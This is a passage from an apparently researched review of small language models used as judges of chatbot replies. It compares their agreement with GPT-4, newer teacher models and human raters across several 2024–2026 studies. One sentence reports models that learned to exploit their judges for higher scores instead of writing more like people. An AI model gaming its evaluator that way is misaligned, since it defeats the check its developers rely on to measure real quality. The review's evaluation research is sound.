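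Themis, another trained judge, is a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers trained on 58 evaluation datasets. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) had both Themis and GPT-4 grade chatbot replies from five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with and without training on conversations. Themis's scores had Pearson correlations of roughly 0.56 to 0.67 with GPT-4's, although Themis rated qualities such as interestingness and GPT-4 rated others, such as turn-taking.

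This was fairly easy because the replies ranged from gibberish to fluent text. Themis's four scores for a reply correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.93, so they largely reflected a single overall judgment. GPT-4's scores correlated even more strongly, at 0.90 to 0.99, perhaps because it gave all four in a single answer.

### Trained judges on each other's tests

Developers usually test a trained judge on data much like its training data. Huang and colleagues instead took four released judges and ran each on the others' test sets. Besides Prometheus, they chose:

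- JudgeLM, a version of Vicuna that learned from GPT-4's grades for pairs of answers by 11 models.
- PandaLM, a version of LLaMA-7B that learned from GPT-3.5's choices between two answers.
- Auto-J, a version of Llama-2-Chat-13B that learned both to choose between answers and to grade single ones.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's test sets, and people supplied those for the other two columns.

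| | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Prometheus's test, new rubrics (r) | MT-Bench conversations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82% | 68% | 0.38 | 49% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66% | 69% | 0.39 | 55% |
| Auto-J-13B | 78% | 72% | 0.59 | 52% |
| Prometheus-13B | 25% | 29% | 0.87 | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 76% | 0.74 | 67% |

JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 on its own test set, but trailed GPT-4 by 8 points on PandaLM's human labels and by 18 points on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trained judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

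The table supports that, but it also shows that the judges can fail when the task changes. Moving to another test of the same kind barely reduced their accuracy. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM. Prometheus, which had not been trained to compare two answers, got only 25% right when asked to compare them on JudgeLM's test. It got 54% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and compared the scores.

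The LLMBar test pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In its four adversarial parts, the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more polished. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of these pairs. The four trained judges did so in only 17% to 47%, worse than chance, because they tended to prefer the better-looking answer. Even on the ordinary part, they scored only 53% to 70%, compared with 94% for GPT-4.

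Changing the judges' instructions also had little effect. On a test of whether a chatbot's reply in a dialogue contains made-up facts, Auto-J was right 63% of the time and GPT-4 85%. With its general prompt, which doesn't mention facts, Auto-J got 65%. JudgeLM and PandaLM didn't reason before giving a verdict, even when prompted to.

Huang and colleagues argue that training turns a language model into a classifier that has merely fitted one dataset. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B that can't write text, on the same data. It reached 81% on JudgeLM's test, against JudgeLM's 82%, and a correlation of 0.81 on Prometheus's test with new rubrics, against 0.87. It did badly only on Auto-J's test, where many texts were too long for it. The high scores evidently don't depend on being able to write an explanation.

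The study compares the trained judges with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it omits an important comparison with the open models they were trained from, Vicuna and LLaMA. Those models might already have preferred the polished wrong answers before they were trained as judges.

*Prometheus 2* supplies the missing before-and-after comparison for one of these weaknesses, the change of task. Kim and colleagues tested how well models chose between two answers, before and after training them only to mark single answers. Mistral-7B's average accuracy barely changed, from 64% to 65%, but its accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 64% to 57%. The average for Mixtral, a larger model, fell from 75% to 64%. Narrow training can therefore damage a skill the model already had. Training a separate copy on each task and merging the copies repaired this, and Mistral's average rose to 74%. But the merged judge still handles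 only those two formats, and its developers concede that it can't follow a checklist or use a ten-point scale as a large commercial model can.

Huang and colleagues propose still using a small trained judge, but keeping its verdict only when it is confident and sending the other cases to GPT-4. They measure confidence by how concentrated the judge's word probabilities are, then subtract the same measure for the untrained model to isolate the effect of training. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was right on 80% of the half it was more confident about, compared with 68% of a random half. Sending the less confident half to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 70% to 78%, one point below GPT-4 alone, for half the price. Nobody seems to have tried this on Soda-Eval, which would be an obvious place to use it because small judges miss faults there.

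### A competition for small judges

In 2025, the organisers of DSTC12 limited entrants to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters because they wanted solutions that don't depend on prompting the largest models (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The test set was newer than FED. Students talked for about 15 turns with one of six chatbots from late 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and then rated the conversation on ten qualities, such as empathy, trust and curiosity.

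Only two teams took part in this task, and neither beat the organisers' entry, Llama-3-8B with a simple prompt. Its average Spearman correlation with the students' ratings was 0.17, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the teams.

These averages are even weaker than they look, because the organisers ignored minus signs when averaging the correlations, in case a team had scored a quality in reverse. With 120 conversations, a judge that gave random scores would average about 0.07. The interval around any single correlation extends nearly 0.2 on either side, so the contest can't reliably rank the three entries. For example, the questions about "skill" and "talent" in the organisers' prompt are almost identical, but Llama's correlations for them were −0.10 and 0.10.

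*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes the better-placed team's four systems. The team prompted three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two small reasoning models. It also trained much smaller models to predict the ratings, either as numbers (regression) or as categories (classification). A hybrid system used either prompting or regression for each quality, depending on which had done better on that quality in validation. The last column below keeps the minus signs.

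| Average correlation with people | Validation | Test | Test, signs kept (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' Llama-3-8B | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Prompted models | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regression | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Classification | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The regression models' correlations fell most on the qualities they had seemed to judge best, from 0.79 in validation to −0.10 on the test for relevance, and from 0.79 to 0.08 for proactivity. When negative correlations are counted as negative, the models still did as well as Llama-3-8B with about a twentieth of its parameters.

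Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and note that the test ratings used different scales from the training ratings. A different scale can't by itself lower a Spearman correlation, but a mixture of scales within the training and validation data could explain the inflated validation results. The four qualities with correlations near 0.7 or 0.8 were all rated on a scale of 0 to 100, yet most of their ratings lay between 6 and 10, probably because the data combined two rounds of collection, one using a ten-point scale and the other a hundred-point scale. A model could then get a high correlation just by recognising which round a conversation came from, which wouldn't help on a test set from a single round.

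The organisers instead suggest that the drop occurred because all the automatic judges favoured conversations with Mistral's chatbot, while people ranked it significantly lower. The organisers don't say why the judges favoured it.

These results are weak evidence about learning from a teacher, because the small models had learned from a very small number of people's ratings. The team had half of the 185 development conversations, plus 244 from FED and another older dataset. It had to guess how the qualities rated in the older datasets matched the new ones, for example by treating "error recovery" as "skill". Soda-Eval's judges had more than 85,000 graded replies to learn from. A judge trained on Soda-Eval would have been a natural entry, but neither team submitted one.

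### A small scorer beside a large model

*DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained model to correct a large one rather than replace it. The small model is a scorer with 66 million parameters. It learned from conversations, each with five good replies and five bad ones that reuse the conversation's words. For example, one bad reply to somebody who says they have just finished an art project is "Finished up with the new book by my favorite author."

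The training places a conversation c and a good reply g close together in the model's internal space, and the bad reply b further away. It reduces

$$\max\big(d(c,g) - d(c,b) + 0.5,\; 0\big)$$

where d is the distance between two texts. The result is zero once the bad reply is at least 0.5 further away than the good one. A further part of the training teaches the model to estimate the probability p that a reply is good. The scorer's mark is 1 − d + p, with d rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A close, probable reply with d = 0.2 and p = 0.9 gets 1.7, and a poor one with d = 0.8 and p = 0.1 gets 0.3.

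On human-written replies to everyday conversations, the scorer recognised 92% of the good ones, while GPT-4 recognised 80%. GPT-4 rejected more of the bad ones, 97% against the scorer's 90%. GPT-4 was thus too strict with unusual but acceptable replies, another instance of the one-to-many problem.

The researchers combined the scorer and the large model in two ways. The first method, SLIDE, uses the scorer's mark when the scorer rates a reply as good, and otherwise relies partly or wholly on the large model. The second, DRE, adds the scorer's results to the large model's prompt, then uses the scorer's mark to scale the large model's score up or down. On the everyday conversations, DRE raised GPT-3.5's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.69, Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.62 to 0.70 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.65 to 0.69. The final correlations are similar because much of the accuracy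 comes from the scorer, which had correlations of 0.60 or more with human ratings by itself.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the scorer only on everyday conversations, and most of the benefit remained when they used it on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Across three large open models, DRE raised the correlation by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.06 for a scorer trained on the same kind of conversation. That is better transfer than most trained judges manage, but the test was also easier, because GPT-4 wrote the new bad replies by the same recipe, again borrowing words from the conversation. Contradictions like those GPT-3.5 makes in Soda-Eval would be a harder test, since the scorer mainly measures whether a reply belongs to its conversation.

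DRE also requires the heavy computation that small judges were meant to avoid. Training the scorer took about three hours, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed about a minute to grade each reply on a single graphics card. At that speed, grading the Soda-Eval test set would take more than eight days.

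## 2025 and 2026, small reasoning models and newer teachers

Since 2024, developers have trained many small models as reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. When asked to grade a conversation, such a model may write thousands of words before giving a score. Researchers have also moved from GPT-4 to newer teachers, partly because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.

### Which versions of GPT-4 are left

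Mendonça and colleagues used gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, to grade Soda-Eval in late March 2024. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed two different shutdown dates for the model, both of which have passed.

| Version | Used as a judge in | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Examples in the MT-Bench paper | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | The study of AI therapists | 23 October 2026 |
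| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | Soda-Eval | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | ComperDial | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | | 14 January 2027 |

By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed the October group among its upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can still call the two GPT-4o versions in the last row, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until 14 January. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. It also says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

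Asking for a dated version, as OpenAI's *GPT-4* page suggests, keeps a judge's behaviour consistent but can't protect a study from a shutdown.

Researchers can now repeat only part of the 2024 measurements. GPT-4's grades for the Soda-Eval replies are public, so anyone can still test a new small judge against them, and anyone with a copy of Phi-3-mini or Llama-3-8B can rerun that model. But the same GPT-4 teacher is no longer available through OpenAI's standard service, so researchers can't use it there to grade new conversations. They also can't have it regrade the old replies, or grade them with the small models' short prompt, to find out why the judges disagreed. OpenAI also scheduled its last versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo for shutdown in September and October, so the commercial judge that the small models matched is gone too.

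### What happens when the teacher changes

A new teacher model may not give the same scores as the old one. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, used three judges to score 22 models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 gave an average of 63.8%, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro gave 60.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 59.0%. The three rankings were nearly identical, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98, but these system-level figures are weak evidence of agreement on single replies.

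*CXReasonAgent* (2026) shows where two teachers can disagree. Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded the same 300 dialogues about chest X-rays, using the same prompts. Their grades were close for the systems built on two large models. For the system built on Qwen3-8B, which made the most mistakes, Gemini-3-Flash counted 42% of dialogues as successful on the strictest measure and GPT-6 Astra counted 31%. Teachers differ little on nearly faultless text, so a change of teacher matters most for the faulty replies that largely determine a correlation.

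*MultiTalk* (2026) gives a rough idea of how closely two newer judges agree on individual conversations. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, open models about twice the size of the largest small ones, graded 100 samples from five speech systems. The Spearman correlations between their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 across three groups of qualities. Closer agreement than that with either model would be a very good result for a small judge. The five systems probably differed in quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

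### Sixteen small judges and two new teachers

In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues published a comparison of 16 small judges with two newer teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Both teachers are open models, so researchers can keep copies and repeat the grading later. Two chatbots, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, each answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, and both teachers then scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

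The small judges got the same prompt as the teachers, so, unlike in Soda-Eval, different instructions can't explain any of the disagreement. The prompt calls for one overall mark and includes no reference answer. The criteria it lists are helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the chatbot keeps track of the context.

Each figure below is the average of four Spearman correlations, one for each combination of teacher and chatbot.

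| | Up to 2 billion parameters | 3 to 4 billion | 7 or 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.07 (1B) | 0.06 | 0.05 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 (1.5B) | −0.07 | 0.22 | – |
| Phi-4, no reasoning | – | 0.07 | – | 0.22 |
| Phi-4, reasoning | – | 0.37 | – | 0.57 and 0.50 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | −0.03 (0.6B), 0.27 (1.7B) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

(The 0.50 belongs to Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a variant of Phi-4-Reasoning. Qwen3 can work with or without reasoning, and the study's settings turn it on when a judge has room for a long answer, as all of them did here.)

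Reasoning models take the top seven places. The only reasoning model that failed was Qwen3-0.6B, which may be too small. No judge without reasoning scored above 0.22.

Size mattered too, but mainly among the reasoning models. Qwen3's agreement with the teachers rose with each increase in size, mostly below 4 billion parameters. Llama's didn't improve between 1 and 8 billion. A reasoning Phi-4 model with 3.8 billion parameters agreed with the teachers more than the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did.

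With 80 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.70, so the test is too small to rank the best four or five judges or to separate Qwen3-4B from Qwen3-14B. The gap between the 1.7B and 14B versions is probably real. The order at the top also depends on the measure. Qwen3-14B had the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.52, and the smallest errors, typically about one point, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus had the highest kappa, at 0.43, for judging whether a conversation deserved at least a 4.

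On that good-or-not question, all eight judges without reasoning agreed with the teachers between 68% and 72% of the time, and most of their kappas were close to 0. This is probably because the teachers rated about 70% of the conversations good and these judges rated nearly all of them good. The five best reasoning judges agreed with the teachers 78% to 84% of the time, so they must have identified a fair number of the bad conversations.

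Llama-3.1-8B wrote half of the conversations it graded, and the Qwen3 judges are related to one of the two teachers. The paper averages over both teachers, so it's impossible to tell whether the Qwen3 judges agreed more with the one they're related to. However, being related to a teacher can't explain why Phi-4-Reasoning did so well.

### The same model with and without reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning itself helps comes from comparing Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning. Microsoft built both on the same base model, with the same number of parameters, and both graded the same conversations with the same prompt. Phi-4's correlation was 0.22, with an interval from about 0 to 0.41, and Phi-4-Reasoning's was 0.57. In the smaller pair, the correlation was 0.07 for Phi-4-mini and 0.37 for its reasoning version.

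Laddha and colleagues fairly call this a near-controlled comparison, but reasoning isn't the only difference. The further training that taught Phi-4-Reasoning to reason may also have changed its knowledge or its grading standards. The settings differed too. Phi-4 always chose the most likely next word, whereas Phi-4-Reasoning chose words with some randomness, which it needs to work properly. Randomness usually adds noise to a single grade, so this probably put the reasoning model at a disadvantage.

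The prompt is a bigger problem because it asks only for a rating, so Phi-4 could reply with just a number, while Phi-4-Reasoning always worked through the conversation first. Chiang and Lee found in 2023 that ChatGPT agreed better with people when it also explained its score. Asking Phi-4 to discuss the conversation before rating it would have shown how much of the gap a different prompt could close.

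Some of the gain from reasoning may come from the maths and coding questions, which make up 20 of the 80 in MT-Bench, because a judge that works through a problem can find out whether the chatbot's answer is right. In 2023, GPT-4 missed far fewer wrong maths answers when it solved the problems first. If much of the gain does come from these questions, reasoning would help less with small talk, where there's often nothing to solve. Correlations for each category of question would help settle this.

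Reasoning didn't help when the same judges graded summaries of news articles and the researchers compared their grades with human grades. Phi-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the human grades, and Phi-4-Reasoning had 0.48. Both the task and the source of the trusted grades differed from the conversation test, so it's hard to say why the advantage disappeared. One possibility is that the teachers in the conversation test are also reasoning models, and that reasoning models tend to detect the same things.

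### Right and wrong answers

Phi-4's poor result is surprising because it scored highest of the 16 models in the other main part of the study. There, a judge saw a question, the correct answer and a chatbot's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. Phi-4 was right 89.6% of the time. Laddha and colleagues conclude that checking answers and grading conversations draw on different abilities.

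Phi-4 came first with a limit of ten tokens, enough for a one-word verdict. When the researchers told it to reason first and allowed it 8,192 tokens, the limit used for the conversations, it fell to 87.2% and seventh place. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 88.2% with that limit. The reasoning model was therefore ahead on both tasks when the two models had the same limit, so the apparent reversal between them comes partly from comparing different settings.

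Reasoning before giving a verdict helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 96% to 86% when it reasoned. Laddha and colleagues found that it followed the chatbot's plausible working and overlooked the final answer, which was wrong. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. Judging a contradiction in a conversation seems closer to WinoGrande, since the judge has to work out who said what.

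When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated their verdicts, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict abandoned it. A majority vote among three of the best judges reached 89.6%, almost exactly the accuracy of Phi-4 alone, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Reasoning also reduces some of the efficiency that makes small judges attractive. Phi-4-Reasoning's answers were so long that the researchers processed at most three at a time, compared with 32 for most other models of 7 billion parameters or more. They also had to split each 14-billion-parameter model across two older graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

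### Why 0.57 can't be compared with 0.30

Small judges' agreement with large ones was 0.30 on Soda-Eval and 0.57 here, but the two tests have too little in common to show that agreement nearly doubled.

| | Soda-Eval | Laddha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4, November 2023 version | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B |
| What the judge grades | One reply in an everyday conversation | Two answers to a user's requests |
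| Who wrote it | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Items per correlation | 12,237 | 80 |
| Teacher's prompt | Longer than the judges' | The same as the judges' |
| Teacher's scores of 4 or 5 | About 86% | Probably about 70% |

Several of these differences should make the newer test easier. Identical prompts remove one source of disagreement, and a judge has more problems to find when a larger share of the conversations are poor. But the newer test wasn't easier for every model. Llama-3-8B reached 0.30 on Soda-Eval, while the slightly later Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.05 on the MT-Bench conversations.

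No one has yet run Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-14B on the Soda-Eval test replies and compared their scores with GPT-4's stored grades, though this would cost little. The earlier figures for Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B would provide a baseline. Having GPT-OSS-120B grade the same replies would show how much the choice of teacher matters. Laddha and colleagues left out GPT-4 because of its cost and because results that depend on it are hard to reproduce.

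### Do small judges benefit from detailed instructions?

A March 2026 study gives some reason to doubt that a fuller prompt would have helped the small models in Soda-Eval much. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges with five kinds of prompt. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer was harmful or matched a reference.

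The researchers dropped weak models in stages, starting with most models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Among the open models of up to 14 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B reached the final round. The researchers also kept three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed criteria, and one that guides the judge through step-by-step reasoning.

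Models with 32 billion parameters or more did best with the most elaborate prompts, especially the step-by-step one. Of the four small finalists, only Qwen2.5 14B did best with it. The others scored higher with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria, with no clear pattern between those two. GPT-4o had the best result overall, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 is high only if a judge both catches most of the bad answers and raises few false alarms.)

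This is weak evidence for a general rule about model size. It covers only four small models, and the elaborate prompts didn't help GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Pro either. One person labelled all 534 test items, which are single answers rather than conversations, and the verdicts are binary. Still, adding instructions evidently doesn't guarantee better judgments from a small model, so a short prompt is worth trying too.

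Small models also gave worse explanations for their verdicts. The researchers rated 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations as good, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were often too general or didn't match its verdict. Jia and colleagues had also seen this mismatch in Falcon-7B. Nearly all the judges did worse after reviewing their first verdicts, with the largest drops for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B.

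Instructions about attitude can lower a small judge's accuracy more when it reasons at length. Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to act as a highly critical academic reviewer. Its accuracy in judging answers as right or wrong fell by about one point when it gave one-word verdicts and by 12 points when it reasoned first, because its reasoning led it to reject correct solutions.

### Narrower questions and judges trained to reason

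A small model without reasoning can still be useful if the question is narrow enough. In the MT-Bench test, Qwen2.5-3B's scores for overall quality did not correlate with the teachers' scores. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which trains models to write what a person would say next, compared the same model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on two specific qualities, similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The two models' scores had correlations above 0.5 on both, though the sample was only 100 items. The researchers considered this agreement sufficient to replace Opus with the small model during training, since calling Opus that often would have cost too much. The paper also shows examples of models that learned to exploit their judges for higher scores instead of writing more like people.

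Researchers have also begun to train small judges to reason, where the Soda-Eval judges had learned to copy a teacher's words. *MENLO* (2025), a project on whether replies in 47 languages sound native, trains Qwen3-4B in both ways. In one version, the model learns to predict the grade directly. In the other, it learns by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at grading the same item, writing its reasoning each time, and each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ. The method, called GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest:

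$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the right grade is 2, the model's four attempts give 5, 4, 2 and 5, and only an exact match earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.7 for the successful attempt and −0.6 for the others. Training makes the reasoning that led to the 2 more likely and the rest less likely. This method needs only a trusted grade for each item, not a teacher's explanation, so the grades can come from either people or GPT-4.

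*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train judges with 8 billion parameters that can use tools as they reason. The training covers reasoning, code and safety, and in most of the tests the judge picks the better of two answers, so the paper doesn't show whether such a judge would grade chatbot replies well.

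A small judge may not always need to write out its verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, which writes its verdicts, with a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal numbers of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers trained the probe on 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43, then used each judge to train a model to answer science questions. The model trained with the probe scored 0.643, and the one trained with Qwen3-8B scored 0.594. The probe needed 2.3 hours of computing, compared with 25 for Qwen3-8B. But GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, so the model trained with the probe may have scored higher partly because it learned GPT-4o's preferences.

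## 2025 and 2026, whether agreement with the teacher means agreement with people

Most figures for small judges measure agreement with a larger model, but chatbot developers usually want to know whether people would agree with the judge. On Soda-Eval, Mendonça and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4 of 0.30, or 0.59 after training. GPT-4's correlation with the average of five volunteers was 0.73. These figures barely constrain how well Phi-3-mini agrees with the volunteers.

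### What two correlations imply about a third

Let a be the small judge's correlation with the teacher and b the teacher's correlation with people. Rescale all three lists of scores so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The small judge's scores S then split into a part that follows the teacher's scores T and a remainder U that has no correlation with them. People's scores H split in the same way, with a remainder V:

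$$S = aT + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;U, \qquad H = bT + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

Multiplying S by H and averaging over all replies gives their correlation. The products of T with U and with V average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{corr}(S,H) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\mathrm{corr}(U,V)$$

The correlation between U and V can be anything from −1 to 1, so the small judge's correlation with people must lie between

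$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With b = 0.73, the correlation with people can be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.87 if a is 0.30, and anywhere from −0.12 to 0.98 if a is 0.59. It is guaranteed to be positive only if a is above about 0.68. The same limits hold for Spearman correlations.

These figures are only bounds. Phi-3-mini would reach −0.43 only if the part of its scores that GPT-4's scores don't explain were perfectly negatively correlated with the corresponding part of people's scores. The formula also assumes that all three correlations come from the same replies, but the 0.73 comes from 100 replies and the other two figures from 12,237.

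A better guess at the small judge's correlation with people depends on why it agrees with the teacher. If its scores are the teacher's scores plus unrelated noise, its correlation with people is ab, where a is its correlation with the teacher and b is the teacher's correlation with people. If both judges instead follow people's scores with independent errors, a is the product of their correlations with people, so the small judge's correlation with people is a/b.

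| Estimated correlation with people, b = 0.73 | a = 0.30 | a = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge imperfectly copies the teacher (ab) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| The judge and the teacher err independently (a/b) | 0.41 | 0.81 |

An off-the-shelf judge is probably closer to the bottom row, and a judge trained on the teacher's grades is probably closer to the top row. Phi-3-mini could therefore have nearly doubled its agreement with GPT-4 while its agreement with people rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. Nobody has checked this on Soda-Eval, but it is consistent with results on the older test sets, where training raised Phi-3-mini's correlations with people by only 0.04 and 0.02.

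Real judges can depart from both rows. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) had two people and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate chatbot replies in 20 conversations. On one chatbot's replies, the two models' ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.79. If o1 is the teacher and DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, multiplying 0.79 by o1's correlation with a person predicts DeepSeek-R1's correlation with that person. For the first person, o1's correlation was 0.58, which predicts 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1, but the actual figure was 0.73. For the second person, o1's correlation was 0.72, which predicts 0.57, but the actual figure was 0.46. All of these figures are noisy because they come from only 20 replies, but agreement with o1 was a poor guide to which person DeepSeek-R1 would agree with.

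### Small judges and people, without a teacher

Comparing a small judge's grades with people's avoids the problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small judges mark 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model and covered facts, maths, reasoning, following instructions and writing.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
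| Pearson r with people's average (95% interval) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| Average overrating, in points | 23 | 10 |
| Same mark on all three attempts | 97% | 92% |

The judges almost always repeated their own marks, so random variation in their answers can't explain the low correlations.

The nine people's marks had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is suspiciously high compared with about 0.7 for pairs of graders in the USR data. GPT-2's answers may have been so plainly right or wrong that anyone would mark them alike, but then the judges' results are worse than they look.

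### Missing empathy and common sense

The teacher's agreement with people also depends on which conversations it judges. In *MEDAL*, revised in January 2026, Mendonça and colleagues tested 12 versions of large models as judges of whole conversations in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Two language models played users who talked with eight open chatbots. GPT-4.1 labelled about 36,000 of these conversations for eight kinds of fault, and the researchers used its labels to choose 100 in each language with a balance of faults and overall scores. Ten language specialists then marked the faults in those 600 conversations and rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

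OpenAI's o3 agreed most closely with the specialists' overall ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48. GPT-5 reached 0.46, and DeepSeek-V3 came last with 0.28. A small judge with o3 as its teacher on these conversations would need a correlation above 0.88 with o3 to guarantee a positive correlation with the specialists.

For each kind of fault, the researchers measured detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags):

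$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Even the best judges in MEDAL had F1 scores below 0.4 on missing empathy and on missing common sense. They came much closer to the specialists on false facts, repetition and unintelligible text. For example, if 40 of the 600 conversations lacked empathy and a judge flagged 20, of which 12 were among the 40, its precision would be 0.6, its recall 0.3 and its F1 0.4.

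The researchers also calculated F1 for recognising conversations without a given fault, and every judge did about as well as the specialists. This is weak evidence that the judges are good, because the judge in the example would score 0.968 and a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.966.

Subjectivity can't be the whole reason judges struggle with empathy, though Mendonça and colleagues suggest it as the explanation. Pairs of specialists generally agreed less about repetition, where the judges came close to human performance, than about missing empathy. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, were 0.28 to 0.40 for repetition, 0.39 to 0.54 for missing empathy and 0.42 to 0.66 for missing common sense.

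The researchers acknowledge that their choice of conversations favours faults that GPT-4.1 could detect. If GPT-4.1 detects half the cases of missing empathy in a large collection, choosing mostly from the conversations it flagged leaves out most of the other half. Faults that GPT-4.1 misses are probably hard for other judges to detect too, so recall is likely to be lower on ordinary conversations than in this test. Precision would probably fall as well, because faults are rarer there and false alarms would make up more of the flags. The scores below 0.4 are therefore more likely to overstate the judges' performance than to understate it.

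MEDAL also gives some reason for caution about small reasoning judges. Laddha and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning agreed with its teachers far more than plain Phi-4 did, but those teachers were reasoning models too. In MEDAL the comparison is with people:

| Spearman correlation with people | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
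| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The researchers write that reasoning models did better except among OpenAI's, but Qwen's overall ratings also got slightly worse. All of these models are far larger than Phi-4, so reasoning may help small judges more. Still, if a judge agrees more with a reasoning teacher, its agreement with people may not rise by the same amount.

### Close agreement in one study and none in another

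Other recent studies seem to contradict each other about how well models judge conversations. In a March 2026 study, Zhang and Traum conclude that models' judgments align closely with people's. They compared replies from two chatbots that play a character, one of which looks up stories to enrich the character, with the reply a person originally wrote.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Two people | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
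|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without stories | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot with stories | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| Original human reply | 3.85 | 4.08 |

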